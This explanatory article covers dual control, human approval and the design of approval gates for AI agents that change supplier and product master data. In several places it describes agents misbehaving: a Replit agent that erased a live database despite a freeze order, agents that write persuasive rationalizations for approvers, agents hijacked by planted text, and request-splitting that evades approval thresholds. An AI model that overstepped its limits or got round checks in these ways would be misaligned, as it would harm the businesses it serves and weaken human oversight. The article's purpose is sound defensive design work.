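# Dual control and human approval for automated changes to master data

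## Master data, sensitive changes and the second approval

Master data are the shared, long-lived records about suppliers, customers, products and stock that an organisation's other processes use. ISO's standard *Data quality* (2016) defines them as data that identify and describe things important to the organisation, and that business transactions refer to through an identifier such as a supplier number. The definition excludes the transactions themselves. An invoice or a payment records one event, while the supplier record holds details used in every transaction with that supplier. *Master data management overview*, from the business software maker SAP, adds that master data change rarely and that many systems share them, so even small inconsistencies quickly cause trouble elsewhere. People in finance often call the same records reference data, though SAP uses that name only for standard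 lists such as currencies and country codes.

A clerk who types a wrong account number into a single payment misdirects only that payment, but typing it into the supplier's record misdirects every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices. The software doesn't flag these payments because each one matches the record.

For this reason, many organisations require a second person, and sometimes a third, to approve any change to such a record. The practice is much older than computers, but it now also has to cover changes made by agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks by calling other systems.

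### Two invented examples

The two examples here use made-up companies and figures. One concerns a counterparty record, which describes an outside party that an organisation trades with or pays. The other concerns an inventory attribute, a property stored for a stock item, such as its dimensions or the number of units in a case.

Suppose a company pays a packaging supplier €20,000 every Friday. An agent that handles supplier correspondence reads a forged email announcing a new bank account and proposes to replace the account number in the supplier's record. If the change goes through on a Monday, then on Friday the payment software matches a genuine invoice to a genuine order and delivery, looks up the account and sends the money to the thief. It does the same on the next two Fridays. The supplier allows two weeks' grace before chasing a late payment, so it first calls on the third Friday,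 an hour after the third payment has left. By then €60,000 has gone to the thief, and the company may well first reply that its ledger shows every invoice as paid.

A wholesaler stocks a cleaning fluid in cases of 12 bottles. An agent tidying up product records proposes changing the case quantity from 12 to 1, perhaps because it found a web page that lists the single bottle. No fraud is involved. The warehouse holds 50 cases, and the ordering software calculates stock in bottles by multiplying cases by case quantity. Once the change takes effect, the calculated stock drops from 600 bottles, exactly the target, to 50. The software reorders up to 600 bottles whenever stock falls below 300, so overnight it calculates that it needs 550 bottles, converts them at one bottle per case, and sends a purchase order for 550 cases. That is 6,600 bottles, when the wholesaler needed none. Meanwhile, a customer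 who wanted 24 bottles receives 24 cases. Somebody will notice by the time the lorry arrives. Changing the case quantity back to 12 takes seconds, but it does not cancel the purchase order or retrieve the customer's surplus.

### What makes a change high-impact

Few people would want a second approval for a change to a supplier's telephone extension. The reason to require one grows stronger as more processes use the field. By that measure, changing the case quantity is more dangerous than changing a supplier's bank account, because only payments depend on the bank account, while stock, ordering, picking and often pricing and freight depend on the case quantity.

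The ranking reverses when the changes are judged by how easily their effects can be undone. A wholesaler can usually send surplus bottles back, whereas a thief will have moved the money on. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a scale from 0 to 10 for harm done by the company's coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and irreversible company-wide harm 10. An edit to master data could score deceptively low on a scale like that, since anyone who kept the old value can restore the field, but the harm comes from transactions that use the changed value before then.

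The number of transactions affected depends on how soon someone notices the error. A lorry with 550 cases is easier to notice than a changed bank account. In the bank-account example, nothing inside the company looks odd, and each week of delay costs another €20,000. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a 2024 draft from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), warns that people may improperly alter data in information systems "without visible evidence" and that users may not readily detect the error.

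The last consideration is how many records change at once. An agent that draws a wrong conclusion about one case quantity may apply it to 4,000 items in a single request, and an approver who samples three of them may pick three that happen to be right.

Payments have amounts, which make it simple to decide which ones to check. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, a guide for Citi's business customers, suggests requiring approval only for certain types or values of transaction, to keep the number of approvals manageable. A new account number has no monetary value, so an organisation has to sort changes to master data mainly by field. It designates some fields as sensitive, and the software holds any change to them until someone other than the requester confirms it (SAP's software has a setting called "sensitive fields").

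### The second person

The requester is the person or agent that proposes a change, and the approver is the person who confirms or rejects it. Dual control is the rule that no party can complete a change alone. Bankers also call it the four-eyes principle or maker-checker, after the maker who creates a request and the checker who approves it. Two-person approval is stricter because it requires approval from two people other than the requester.

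The gap between these rules widens once an agent makes the requests. Under a maker-checker rule, one employee proposes a change and another approves it, so two people look at it. If a company replaces the first employee with an agent and keeps the same rule, only one person, the approver, looks at the change.

The meaning of "dual control" varies between industries. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners, separates dual control from joint custody. Under dual control, one person verifies or approves the work of another. Joint custody makes two people equally accountable for the physical protection of something, such as a vault that needs two keys. In the payment card industry, the PCI Security Standards Council's glossary entry *dual control* describes two parties who are equally responsible for protecting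 materials such as a cryptographic key, which is close to what bank examiners mean by joint custody. The examiners' definition of dual control is the useful one for master data. Their manual advises that "master file changes" should require special codes or terminal keys from two people.

Segregation of duties is a broader idea that divides tasks so that nobody has all the permissions needed to commit a fraud and hide it. In the examiners' example, a loan officer should not pay out the loan. Similarly, anyone who can edit a supplier's bank details should not also release payments. Two people who conspire can still get round this protection; the US federal guidance reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* refers to reducing malevolent activity "without collusion".

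An approval gate implements any of these rules in software by stopping a proposed action until a recorded decision allows it.

These controls serve the two purposes given in *Internal Routine and Controls*: one person's work proves the accuracy of another's, and fraud becomes less likely. A control can serve one purpose without the other. A form that makes a clerk type the account number twice will catch slips, but it won't stop a clerk who means to steal. If a manager from another department signs off every change to stock records, her name in the log may well deter a thief. But if she doesn't know how the cleaning fluid is packed, she will approve a change to its case quantity without knowing whether it is correct.

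The forged email falls between the two, because nobody inside the company is dishonest, yet the result is a fraud. A second approver helps only if he learns something the requester did not know. Reading the same email and the agent's summary of it is a primed check, because it starts from somebody else's answer. To make an independent check, he would telephone the supplier on a number already on file and ask for the account details. A second login is not enough by itself to meet the definition of *dual authorization* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. That definition is about as strict as it should be, requiring at least two authorised persons, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures".

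### Where the rule came from

Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, traces the two-person rule to the transport of gold, about a century before the nuclear launch keys that many people associate with it. In 1855 a British railway carried bullion towards Paris in safes with two locks, each with its own key, and kept the keys off the train. Thieves with helpers inside the railway took wax impressions of both keys, one of which lay in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone, and stole part of the gold before it reached the coast.

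Bankers then made the practice routine, largely because they feared lawsuits. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised that two people attend every opening and closing of a safe-deposit vault. Ten years later, safe-deposit boxes commonly needed two keys, the customer's and the company's. Early locks requiring two separate codes appeared on nuclear weapons around 1958, and a presidential memorandum of 1962 dealt with their use on weapons that NATO members operated. From at least 1993, the US Air Force also required each of the two people to be able to detect a wrong or unlawful act quickly. As Pedersen notes, simply watching a colleague work was no longer enough. In finance, the same principle moved from vaults to paperwork, where one employee verifies what another has entered.

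Pedersen also describes two robberies in which two-person control failed. In 1983, robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow poured a flammable liquid over the two guards who held the keys and combinations to the vault. An employee had told them whom to threaten. In Belfast in 2004, a gang took relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage, and the officials, who had vault keys, let the robbers in. Two-person control protects against one person acting alone, but much less against pressure on both. To address collusion, the federal guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* suggests rotating who approves.

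A vault's second lock works even when its keyholder is distracted, as long as he has kept the key secure, but the second approval of a data change is worth only as much as the attention the approver gives it. This difference matters more here than coercion does. The bank examiners' manual rates automated dual control above manual procedures when it is "used conscientiously", which is an important condition.

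### When the requester is an agent

A clerk who maintains supplier records might propose a handful of changes in a day, while an agent can work through the whole file overnight. The closest experience so far comes from coding tools, where, according to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day. In *Running auto mode in production*, also published by Anthropic, Vorwerck calls human review the bottleneck once agent sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic was promoting an automatic substitute for those prompts, so it had a reason to stress the burden. Even so, if an independent check of a bank account takes a ten-minute telephone call, 60 requests a day will take ten hours, and reviewers will probably start skipping the calls.

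The problem is worse because other software may read a new value within seconds of the approval, which leaves little time to reconsider.

The explanation an agent attaches to its request can mislead the person approving it. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers warn that an agent could produce "persuasive rationalizations", for instance that a target definitely belongs to it. They therefore remove the agent's own prose from what their automatic checker reads, so that the checker judges the action alone. A human approver is likely to see a tidy explanation right beside the button. A clerk's muddled note sometimes reveals a muddled request, but an agent can write just as smoothly about the wrong supplier as about the right one. In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the closest match by name and tried to delete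 it. The same mistake could happen in supplier files, which are full of near-identical names. Anthropic's engineers also describe agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, and text planted in a document that hijacks the agent reading it, which a forged email could also do.

Kayhan relies on the checker partly to deter employees from fraud, but the risk of dismissal does not deter an agent. Any remaining deterrence has to work on the people who configure the agent or control what it reads.

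Approval fatigue occurs when people receive many approval requests, most of them harmless, and "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as Anthropic's engineers put it. In the company's own test, paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were judging commands in a test environment, so an accountant who knows her suppliers might do much better, or might do no better after six months of the same screen. Adding another approver may not solve the problem because of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others are believed to share the task.

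Judging how much protection the second approval still gives after months of use requires two figures. The miss rate is the share of bad changes that approvers let through, and the false alarm rate is the share of good changes they stop. Both are needed because an approver who rejects everything misses nothing but also stops every good change. The miss rate is harder to measure, since a bad change that gets through looks like a good one at the time. An organisation can measure it with seeded test changes, which are deliberately wrong but harmless requests placed in the queue. Without such a test, a company whose approvers accept 99 requests in 100 cannot tell whether the requests are good or the approvers have stopped reading them.

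## How business systems and rules require a second person

Companies that keep their supplier records in SAP's software can switch on a built-in second approval instead of building their own. Manuals for such features, and the laws and standards behind them, describe what a control should do, but not how often an approver catches a bad change. SAP's support notes contain a little more information, since many of them respond to customers whose software behaved in ways they hadn't expected, but they don't include miss rates either.

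### Dual control on a supplier's bank account

SAP offers dual control for customer and supplier records. An administrator first lists the sensitive fields. In an article for SAPinsider, a publication for SAP users, the consultant Stef Cornelissen works through an example in which the list includes the supplier's bank account number.

When a clerk saves a new account number in a supplier's record, the software blocks the supplier from the payment run, the batch job that pays due invoices together. It also prompts the clerk to have another person confirm the change, and shows an error message if he tries to confirm it himself. A second authorised clerk finds the supplier on a list of changed records, reviews the change, and confirms or rejects it. Once she confirms it, the next payment run includes the supplier again. Any run before then leaves the supplier's invoices unpaid and puts them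 on an exception list with a note about the unconfirmed change.

Cornelissen writes that the change takes effect only after a colleague approves it. According to SAP's documentation, the change takes effect immediately and only the payment run waits for approval. SAP's account is the safer one to rely on. The two are hard to tell apart from the payment run alone, but the difference matters a good deal for everything else that reads the record.

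In the example of the forged email, the agent replaces the packaging supplier's account number with the thief's on Monday. Friday's payment run skips the supplier, so the €20,000 stays in the company's bank account. If the approver calls the supplier, she uncovers the fraud. If she instead reads the same email and confirms the change the following week, the next run pays the thief €40,000 for both weeks.

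The second person may also do nothing. According to SAP, the payment block then stays in place and the software does not restore the old value. The supplier goes unpaid, and when somebody complains, the quickest way to resolve the complaint is to press "confirm".

SAP's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the second person rejects a change. The setup instructions for sensitive fields say the block ends when that person "confirms or rejects" the change, but the general description says it continues until somebody confirms. If rejection lifted the block while the new value stayed in the record, the payment run would pay a thief whose change the approver had just rejected. That probably doesn't happen, because SAP's *Not able to edit the vendor/customer master sensitive fields after refusal* describes users who refuse a change and afterwards get a message that the changes "have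 not yet been confirmed". A company can check its own system in ten minutes by rejecting a change to a dummy supplier and looking at the next payment run.

According to the error text that Cornelissen reproduces, a clerk can confirm a record only if they have not changed any of its sensitive fields since the last confirmation. If two clerks both change sensitive fields while the record is waiting, a third has to confirm it. Apart from this restriction, the clerks can have identical permissions. Cornelissen therefore recommends the feature to small finance departments, which lack the staff to permanently assign editing and approving to different people.

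Software that requires a second person to confirm a change can only compare user IDs. If an accountant tells an agent to update a supplier's bank account and the agent does so under its own login, the accountant can then confirm the change under hers. The log shows two users, although only one person considered the change. If the agent works under the accountant's login instead, the software stops her from confirming, which is the better result. A company that gives agents their own logins therefore needs an extra rule to keep the people who instruct an agent from approving its requests.

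### Payments and records outside the check

The largest gap is in manual payments. SAP requires confirmation of changes before an automatic payment run or cheque printing, but it does not check for unconfirmed changes in ordinary manual payments. SAP intends the block to stop only "inadvertent payments", such as those in an automatic run. In a forum post, Arith (2015) describes a company where staff had entered an invoice and made a manual payment for an unconfirmed supplier, although the payment run excluded that supplier.

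This gap is dangerous because the new account number is already in the record. If the packaging supplier rings to chase its overdue invoice, a clerk in accounts payable may decide to pay it by hand. If he takes the account number from the record, the money goes to the thief, and nothing warns him. The block makes things slightly worse in this case because it caused the delay that led him to pay by hand.

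Employees can also still create purchase orders for an unconfirmed supplier. This hardly matters when the unconfirmed change is to a bank account, because an order sends no money. Blocking only payments is a bigger weakness for customer records. Cornelissen points out that companies make little or no use of the payment program for customers, so blocking a customer from it stops almost nothing. Marking a customer's fields as sensitive mostly produces a list of changes to review.

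The approver's screen does not always show what has changed. SAP's *Sensitive fields for dual control not displaying changes in supplier bank account* describes a case in which a new bank account triggers the control but does not appear among the changes to sensitive fields. The approver knows that something about the supplier has changed but cannot see there the account number she is supposed to check. SAP's *Supplier bank account change can't be found in 'Changes to Sensitive Fields'* reports the same behaviour in other editions of the software. According to SAP's *FK09 doesn't display All changes to Sensitive Fields*, if someone edits the supplier again before she reviews it, the record keeps the date and time of the first change. An approver who relies on the date could confirm a later edit without knowing about it.

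Customers told SAP that one of its simplified apps saved a new bank account without asking for a second approval. SAP replied that these apps cannot display warnings, and its *The confirmation of Bank Data changed is missing in the Fiori APPs* describes the omission as deliberate. The system may still have blocked payments to those suppliers, but without a warning, the clerk who entered the change could believe it was finished.

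A company can also believe it has protected a field when it has not. SAP's setup menu offers the supplier's email address as a sensitive field, but choosing it has no effect. SAP's *Email fields ... are not supported for dual control* explains that the menu lists the field by mistake. The gap matters because a fraudster who plans to announce a new bank account by email would benefit from first changing the address on file.

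Approvers must also confirm or reject each change individually, which SAP says is for security. This is sensible when a clerk changes five suppliers in a day, but an agent that updates 4,000 supplier records overnight leaves 33 hours of confirmations, even at 30 seconds each. Cornelissen already warned companies not to "overdo it" with sensitive fields, because every change to one delays payments.

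The documentation is less clear about whether dual control covers new suppliers, which a thief might create if he cannot change an existing supplier's account. SAP's general description mentions only changes. Yet when a company moves its old records into the cloud version of the software, SAP treats the imported records as changes that someone must confirm later. *Restrict Dual Control for Vendor Bank Details to Changes Only, Exclude Creation* records a request from other customers who want dual control for new bank details on existing suppliers but not on suppliers they are just creating. They probably would not ask for this if creation never triggered the control, but their request does not establish how every edition behaves. A company could also test this by creating a dummy supplier.

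For large imports, SAP suggests turning dual control off and switching it on again afterwards. While it is off, changes by employees or agents take effect without a second person's approval, as do any errors in the imported records. Companies can also exempt suppliers who are employees, using a setting described in SAP's *How to exclude Employee BPs from the Dual Control Process*. There may be good administrative reasons for this exemption, but it relaxes a control against employee fraud for changes to employees' own bank details.

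### Keeping the new value out of the live record

This kind of dual control covers customers and suppliers, so it doesn't help the wholesaler with the cleaning fluid, where the case quantity belongs to a product. SAP sells separate software, Master Data Governance, that also covers products and uses a different method called staging. It keeps proposed data in a "staging area" and approved data in an "active area", and other business processes read only the active area. The old version stays in use until somebody approves the request.

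SAP's *Change Request Processing* describes the change request process for products. The requester writes a change request, which the software stores in the staging area and sends to a master data steward, an employee responsible for the quality of the records. If the steward rejects the request, it goes back to the requester, who can correct or drop it. If the steward approves it, the software runs a validity check and, if it finds no errors, copies the new data into the active area.

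Suppose the agent proposes changing the case quantity from 12 to 1 under this system. Until the steward decides, the ordering software still uses 12, calculates 600 bottles in stock and orders nothing, so there is nothing to undo if the steward rejects the change. If the steward approves it, every process starts using 1 at the same time, and the order for 550 cases goes out that night. The validity check may well miss the error, because 1 is an ordinary case quantity.

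While a change waits, the two designs therefore leave other processes in quite different positions:

| While the change waits | Dual control on sensitive fields | Staged change request |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the live record | New | Old |
| Automatic payment run | Skips the supplier | Pays the old account |
| Ordinary manual payment | Can go to the new account | Can go to the old account |
| Purchase orders | Continue | Continue, using the old data |
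| If nobody ever decides | New value and payment block both remain | Old value remains in use |

Staging is clearly safer against the forged email, because the thief's account number is not in the live record, where a payment run or a helpful clerk could use it. It works badly when the change is genuine. If the supplier has closed its old account, a staged request leaves the payment run sending money there until someone approves the change, whereas dual control holds the money back. A company could combine the two by staging the new account number and suspending payments to the supplier. It would then occasionally pay late, but this usually costs less than sending money to a fraudulent account.

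Staging protects a record only if everyone goes through the queue. SAP's *MDG-AF* describes a user who requests a change to a product while a colleague edits the same field directly in the live record. The live record then no longer matches the copy the software took when the request began, which SAP's *Handle the Snapshot Differences* (2023) calls a snapshot difference. The software blocks activation of the request. If someone refreshes the copy to clear the error, activating the request replaces the colleague's newer value with the requested one.

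Patel (2018) encountered a worse version of this problem. A product had a price of 100 at one plant, and someone requested that it be added to a second plant. While the request was waiting for approval, a colleague changed the price at the first plant to 200. Approving the request reset that price to 100, so the approver unknowingly reversed the price change by agreeing to the new plant. In the same way, approving a harmless detail could restore an old, wrong case quantity. A later reply in the thread mentions an extension of the refresh function that carries the newer value into the waiting request, which should prevent this where companies have installed it.

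An agent with permission to write to the live record can bypass the steward, so removing that permission is as important as building the queue. The company also decides which fields the queue covers. According to SAP's *Learning Workflow Basics*, fields outside the queue can still enter the live record by import, without a change request.

SAP's *Substitution without authorization is able to approve change request* describes an approver who named a stand-in with no authority to approve requests, but the stand-in could approve them anyway. A single approval can also let through a bulk error, because one request in Master Data Governance can change many products together, whereas supplier confirmations are made one by one.

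### What the rules require

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney made separation of duties part of a set of rules for software. They argued that military work on computer security had concentrated on keeping data secret, while businesses cared more about keeping data correct. Their paper prompted a meeting that October. According to NIST's record of the meeting, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they based their policy on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

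Users may change the data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. Such a change is called a well-formed transaction. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and someone must certify that the list separates duties properly. A person who certifies a program may not run it. Under these rules, a company could let an agent run the program that proposes a new bank account but not the one that confirms it, and the agent would not be allowed any control over the list. These rules do not require a second approval for every change.

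A fixed list cannot easily handle an arrangement like SAP's, in which either of two clerks may confirm a change, depending on who made it. Nash and Poland raised this kind of difficulty in their reply to Clark and Wilson. They described a commercial separation-of-duty policy that depends on what users have already done, and showed that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria of the time were not enough to enforce it. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but failed Clark and Wilson's rules, so departing from the 1987 model doesn't necessarily make a system bad.

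NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, treats dual authorization, or two-person control, as a separate requirement from separation of duties. The text reproduced by myctrl.tools requires two authorised individuals to approve an action, but it lets each organisation choose which actions need this and does not single out supplier records. It also cautions against requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response. Waiting for a second approval perhaps should not delay a change that stops the sale of a contaminated food product, though a new bank account can nearly always wait.

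NIST's general rules on access include "processes acting on behalf of users" among the parties whose access an organisation must control, so an agent needs permissions of its own. But dual authorization calls for two individuals. On a natural reading, an agent's request approved by one employee involves only one individual, even though SAP's software would accept that combination.

NIST's guidance on separation of duties asks organisations to identify the duties they want to keep apart and to set access permissions accordingly. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* adds that the security staff who manage access should not also manage the audit functions, and that violations can span several systems. For instance, a check inside SAP would not reveal that the employee who edits supplier accounts there can also release payments on the bank's website.

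The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission defines that control to include reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management has authorised. The definition doesn't require two approvers or mention master data, but a company can use dual control over supplier accounts to help support its assessment.

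The act is concerned with material errors, so it leaves out many smaller losses. Losing €60,000 to a forged email would ruin some firms but would be too small to be material in a multinational's accounts. Auditors also depend heavily on records of approval. SAP's reports list who changed each sensitive field and who confirmed it, but an auditor who samples them can't tell whether the approver telephoned the supplier or approved the change without looking at it.

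The European Union's AI Act requires checks by at least two people for one narrow use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by face. Under Article 14(5), in the text published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which exempts many of the uses that people worry about most. An introductory recital to the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

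The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 14(5) does not cover changes to master data, such as replacing a supplier's account number, because they do not identify people by face or fingerprint. It therefore does not require a company whose agent makes such changes to have even one person confirm them.

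## How an approval gate for a software agent works

AI coding tools often ask permission before running a risky command because their makers built in those prompts. A company that runs its own agent on the supplier file overnight gets no prompts unless it builds them. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from autumn 2026, explains how to do so. Its examples are university tasks such as publishing grades, but the same steps apply to changing a supplier's bank account.

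### From proposal to changed record

The agent can file change requests but has no login that can write to the supplier file. In the example of the forged email, it reads the message on Monday and creates a request that names the supplier, the field, the current account number, the proposed one and the email it relied on. Telling an agent not to make changes is a much weaker control. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database even though its user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes. UT Austin traces the damage partly to a single login that gave access to both test and live data.

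Filing a request also forces the agent to specify its changes before making them. If an accountant tells an agent with full access to "bring the supplier details up to date", the agent works out which suppliers and values to change as it makes the changes, so nobody can see and approve the values beforehand.

Software then validates the request, mainly so that the approver doesn't have to read requests that could never have been right. It checks that the request is complete, that the supplier exists and that this agent may propose changes to this field. A request to change a supplier's record fails if it comes from an agent that should only change product records. The thief's request passes because his account is real and its number has the right length.

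The next step sorts the request by how much damage the change could do and how easily someone could undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) first applies rules that forbid an action, then rules that allow one automatically, and leaves the remaining decisions to a person. A company might forbid agents from changing employees' bank details but let them correct marketing descriptions without approval.

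UT Austin sorts an agent's actions into five tiers, from reading data, which needs no approval, to destroying it, which needs two people or an emergency procedure. Reversible edits to shared material only trigger a notification, while actions with outside consequences, such as sending an email, need a person to approve that exact action. Entering a new bank account could fall into either of these tiers, because the edit is reversible but the payments that follow usually aren't. Since UT Austin advises sorting by impact, it belongs in the stricter tier, as does a change to a case quantity.

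The agent shouldn't do this sorting itself. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a separate policy engine that applies fixed rules. They work at SuperAgentX AI, a software vendor, and summarise the engine in one line:

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, including the requester and context, and Π is the company's set of policies. The engine returns a decision d and a list of obligations Γ, such as human approval or an audit record. For the bank account, d might be "allow" and Γ might include approval from someone other than the requester. Because the rules are fixed, a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't change the result.

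The request then goes to an approver who has authority over supplier records and is not the requester. Her screen should show the old account number, the new one, the original email and the payments that will use the account, in this case €20,000 on Friday. Seeing that sum may persuade her to make a ten-minute telephone call. The software should take these details directly from the supplier file and the invoice ledger, because an agent that has misread an email will also summarise it wrongly.

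If the reviewer approves the request, the software ties her decision to the exact values in it, checks that the record hasn't changed in the meantime, and passes the request to a separate program that makes the change. This program accepts only approved requests and has its own identity, which the agent cannot use. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) describes the danger of omitting this separation. An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments combines under one identity controls that companies spent decades separating.

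The last step is logging. UT Austin's log entries, called receipts, include the approver's identity, the login used, the expected and actual effects, and a way to reverse the change. The program finds the actual effect by reading the record back, since the agent's own report isn't evidence that the change happened.

The agent must not be able to edit the audit log. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's cloud platform, includes sample code for an "immutable" audit log. But the code creates an ordinary database table in the agent's own storage and does nothing to prevent later changes to the rows. A company that copies this code should move the log to a place where the agent can't edit it.

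### Tying an approval to the exact change

A digest, also called a hash, is a short string of characters that software computes from a piece of data. UT Austin uses SHA-256, a method that turns a request of any length into 64 characters. The same request always produces the same digest, and changing a single character of the request produces a very different one.

Suppose the packaging supplier really has changed banks. The agent's request reads:

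`supplier 20417; bank account; old 30417725; new 58201946; record version 12`

The approver telephones the supplier, who reads out the new account number, 58201946. She approves the request, and the software stores its digest with her name and the time. Before the change is written to the master data, the last digit of the new number changes from 6 to 7, perhaps through a bug or because the agent has "corrected" the request after reading another email. The program that writes the change computes the digest of the altered request and stops because it doesn't match the approved one. Somebody then has to file a new request and get it approved. If the software had recorded only that she approved "a new bank account for supplier 20417", her approval would have covered the altered number too.

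A digest is not secret, so anyone who has the altered request can compute a matching one. The protection therefore depends on denying the agent access to the stored approvals, where it could replace the original digest with the new one. The approver's screen also has to display the same data that the digest covers. If she reads a summary with one number while the request contains another, the gate will let through a number she never saw. The digest guarantees only that the company writes what she approved, so she still has to catch a thief's number that was in the request from the start.

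The digest covers the request, but the supplier's record may change while the request waits. Many systems give each record a version number that rises with every edit. If the agent prepared its request at version 12 and a colleague then marks the supplier as closed, the record moves to version 13 and the writing program stops. UT Austin advises preparing a new request and never extending the old approval to cover the changed record. This version check would have caught the problem Patel encountered, in which approving one change to a product silently reversed a colleague's new price.

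The program should check the version and write the new value in one indivisible database operation. Otherwise, another edit can occur between the check and the write.

Tying an approval to the version of the whole record can be too strict, because correcting the spelling of a street would void the approval. A company could instead tie it to the fields that the approver relied on, such as the supplier's name, status and contact details. Including the cleaning fluid's current stock level would be a mistake, because every sale would void the approval. In a similar exercise at UT Austin, students decide whether each extra field adds enough safety to justify the inconvenience.

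Approvals should also expire. In UT Austin's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes and contains a nonce, a random value that the program accepts only once. If the supplier returns to its old bank next month, nobody can reuse the earlier approval to switch the account again. The 15 minutes start when the approver decides, so they don't limit the time for her telephone call. Cloudflare's sample sets a limit of seven days for making the decision itself.

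Cloudflare also offers a way to pause an agent's program just before a protected call. It records the call's details and, after approval, runs the program again, taking the results of earlier calls from a log. The approved details therefore stay the same. But if the program looked up the supplier's record before the pause, the second run uses the logged result, which may be days old, so the check for changes has to come after the approval.

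### Who counts as the second person

If an agent has its own login and the software compares only user IDs, an accountant can tell the agent to request a change and then approve it herself. Whether this counts as dual control depends on how the company regards the agent.

Some companies may treat the agent as one party and the accountant as the other. This gives some protection against error. For example, a warehouse manager who knows the product will probably reject an agent's proposal to change the case quantity from 12 to 1. The arrangement works best when the agent runs on a schedule and the approver had no part in the request. Even then, the forged email succeeds if the approver doesn't telephone the supplier. The arrangement gives no protection against a dishonest accountant, because she can tell the agent to enter her own account number and then approve the change. Cloudflare's sample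 code for requests with several approvers wouldn't exclude her either, because it rejects a second approval from the same user but doesn't compare the approvers with the requester.

Alternatively, the gate can treat an agent as acting for whoever instructed it. The accountant is then the requester, and a colleague has to approve the change. To steal, she needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, as she did before the company had agents. This rule helps less against error, because she may have told the agent to "process this week's supplier emails" without opening any of them. Her colleague is then still the only person who looks at the account number.

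This rule is also harder to enforce. The software has to attach the accountant's identity to every request, even when her agent passes the work to another agent. A scheduled agent has no obvious instructor, so the company should treat anyone who can edit its instructions as a requester and bar them from approving its changes. Even with these measures, only a check against another source exposes the forged email, where the agent is in effect following the thief's instructions.

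A more permissive view accepts a second AI model as the checker, because a model doesn't get bored and can examine 4,000 items without skipping any. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) object in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that text planted to manipulate the agent can also manipulate the checking model, and that a model cannot supply information missing from what it reads. Both objections apply to master data. A second model that reads the forged email has no more evidence than the first. Two models that read the web page about the single bottle may both conclude that a case contains one bottle, especially if they are copies of the same model. A dishonest employee can't bribe the checking model, but may be able to learn by trial and error which explanations it accepts.

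Wang and colleagues also argue that people are the only reliable source on what they want an agent to do. This argument is weaker for a bank account, because whether number 58201946 belongs to the packaging supplier is a matter of fact, and the approver doesn't know the answer until she calls. A model that could verify the number with the supplier's bank would be a better check than a person who rereads the email.

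For changes to bank accounts, it is safest to treat the person who instructed the agent as the requester and have someone else check the details with the supplier. If a company wants two people to look at the account number, it needs two approvers, because the requester may never have seen it. Few people could profit from a wrong case quantity, so one approver who knows the product is probably enough for that change. A second model can reject obvious mistakes before they reach a person, but it shouldn't count as an approver.

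### Bulk and split changes

An agent cleaning the wholesaler's product file may ask to change 4,000 case quantities in one request. A single digest can cover the whole list, so nobody can add or alter an item after approval. But the digest doesn't help the approver judge whether the changes are right, and the list is too long for her to check every item.

If the agent made the same mistake throughout, such as reading "per bottle" prices as "per case", checking a handful of items will reveal it. Scattered mistakes are much harder to find. If 40 of the 4,000 changes are wrong, an approver who checks three at random has a 97% chance of finding none of the mistakes. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to check about 290, which takes nearly two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. The approval software should choose the sample, since the agent may pick the clearest cases.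 The software can also list unusual changes separately, such as any that divide a case quantity by 12.

Some of the 4,000 records will probably change while the request waits for approval, and voiding the whole request over one changed record would be impractical. The software can instead save each record's version, apply the changes to records whose version still matches, and send the rest back.

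Limiting how fast approved changes take effect adds further protection. Huang and Zhou recommend layered limits, including caps on spending and request rates, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. The wholesaler could apply 200 changes a day and review each night's purchase orders before continuing. The full list would take 20 days, but a mistaken order for 550 cases would appear after the first night, with most of the file still unchanged.

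An agent can get around an approval threshold by splitting a large change into smaller requests. If requests for more than 100 items need a second approver, 40 requests for 100 items each will avoid the rule. The agent may do this without intending to evade the rule, because splitting a rejected request is an obvious way to finish the job. The software should therefore add up changes over a week or so by field and by the person behind them, across every agent that person uses.

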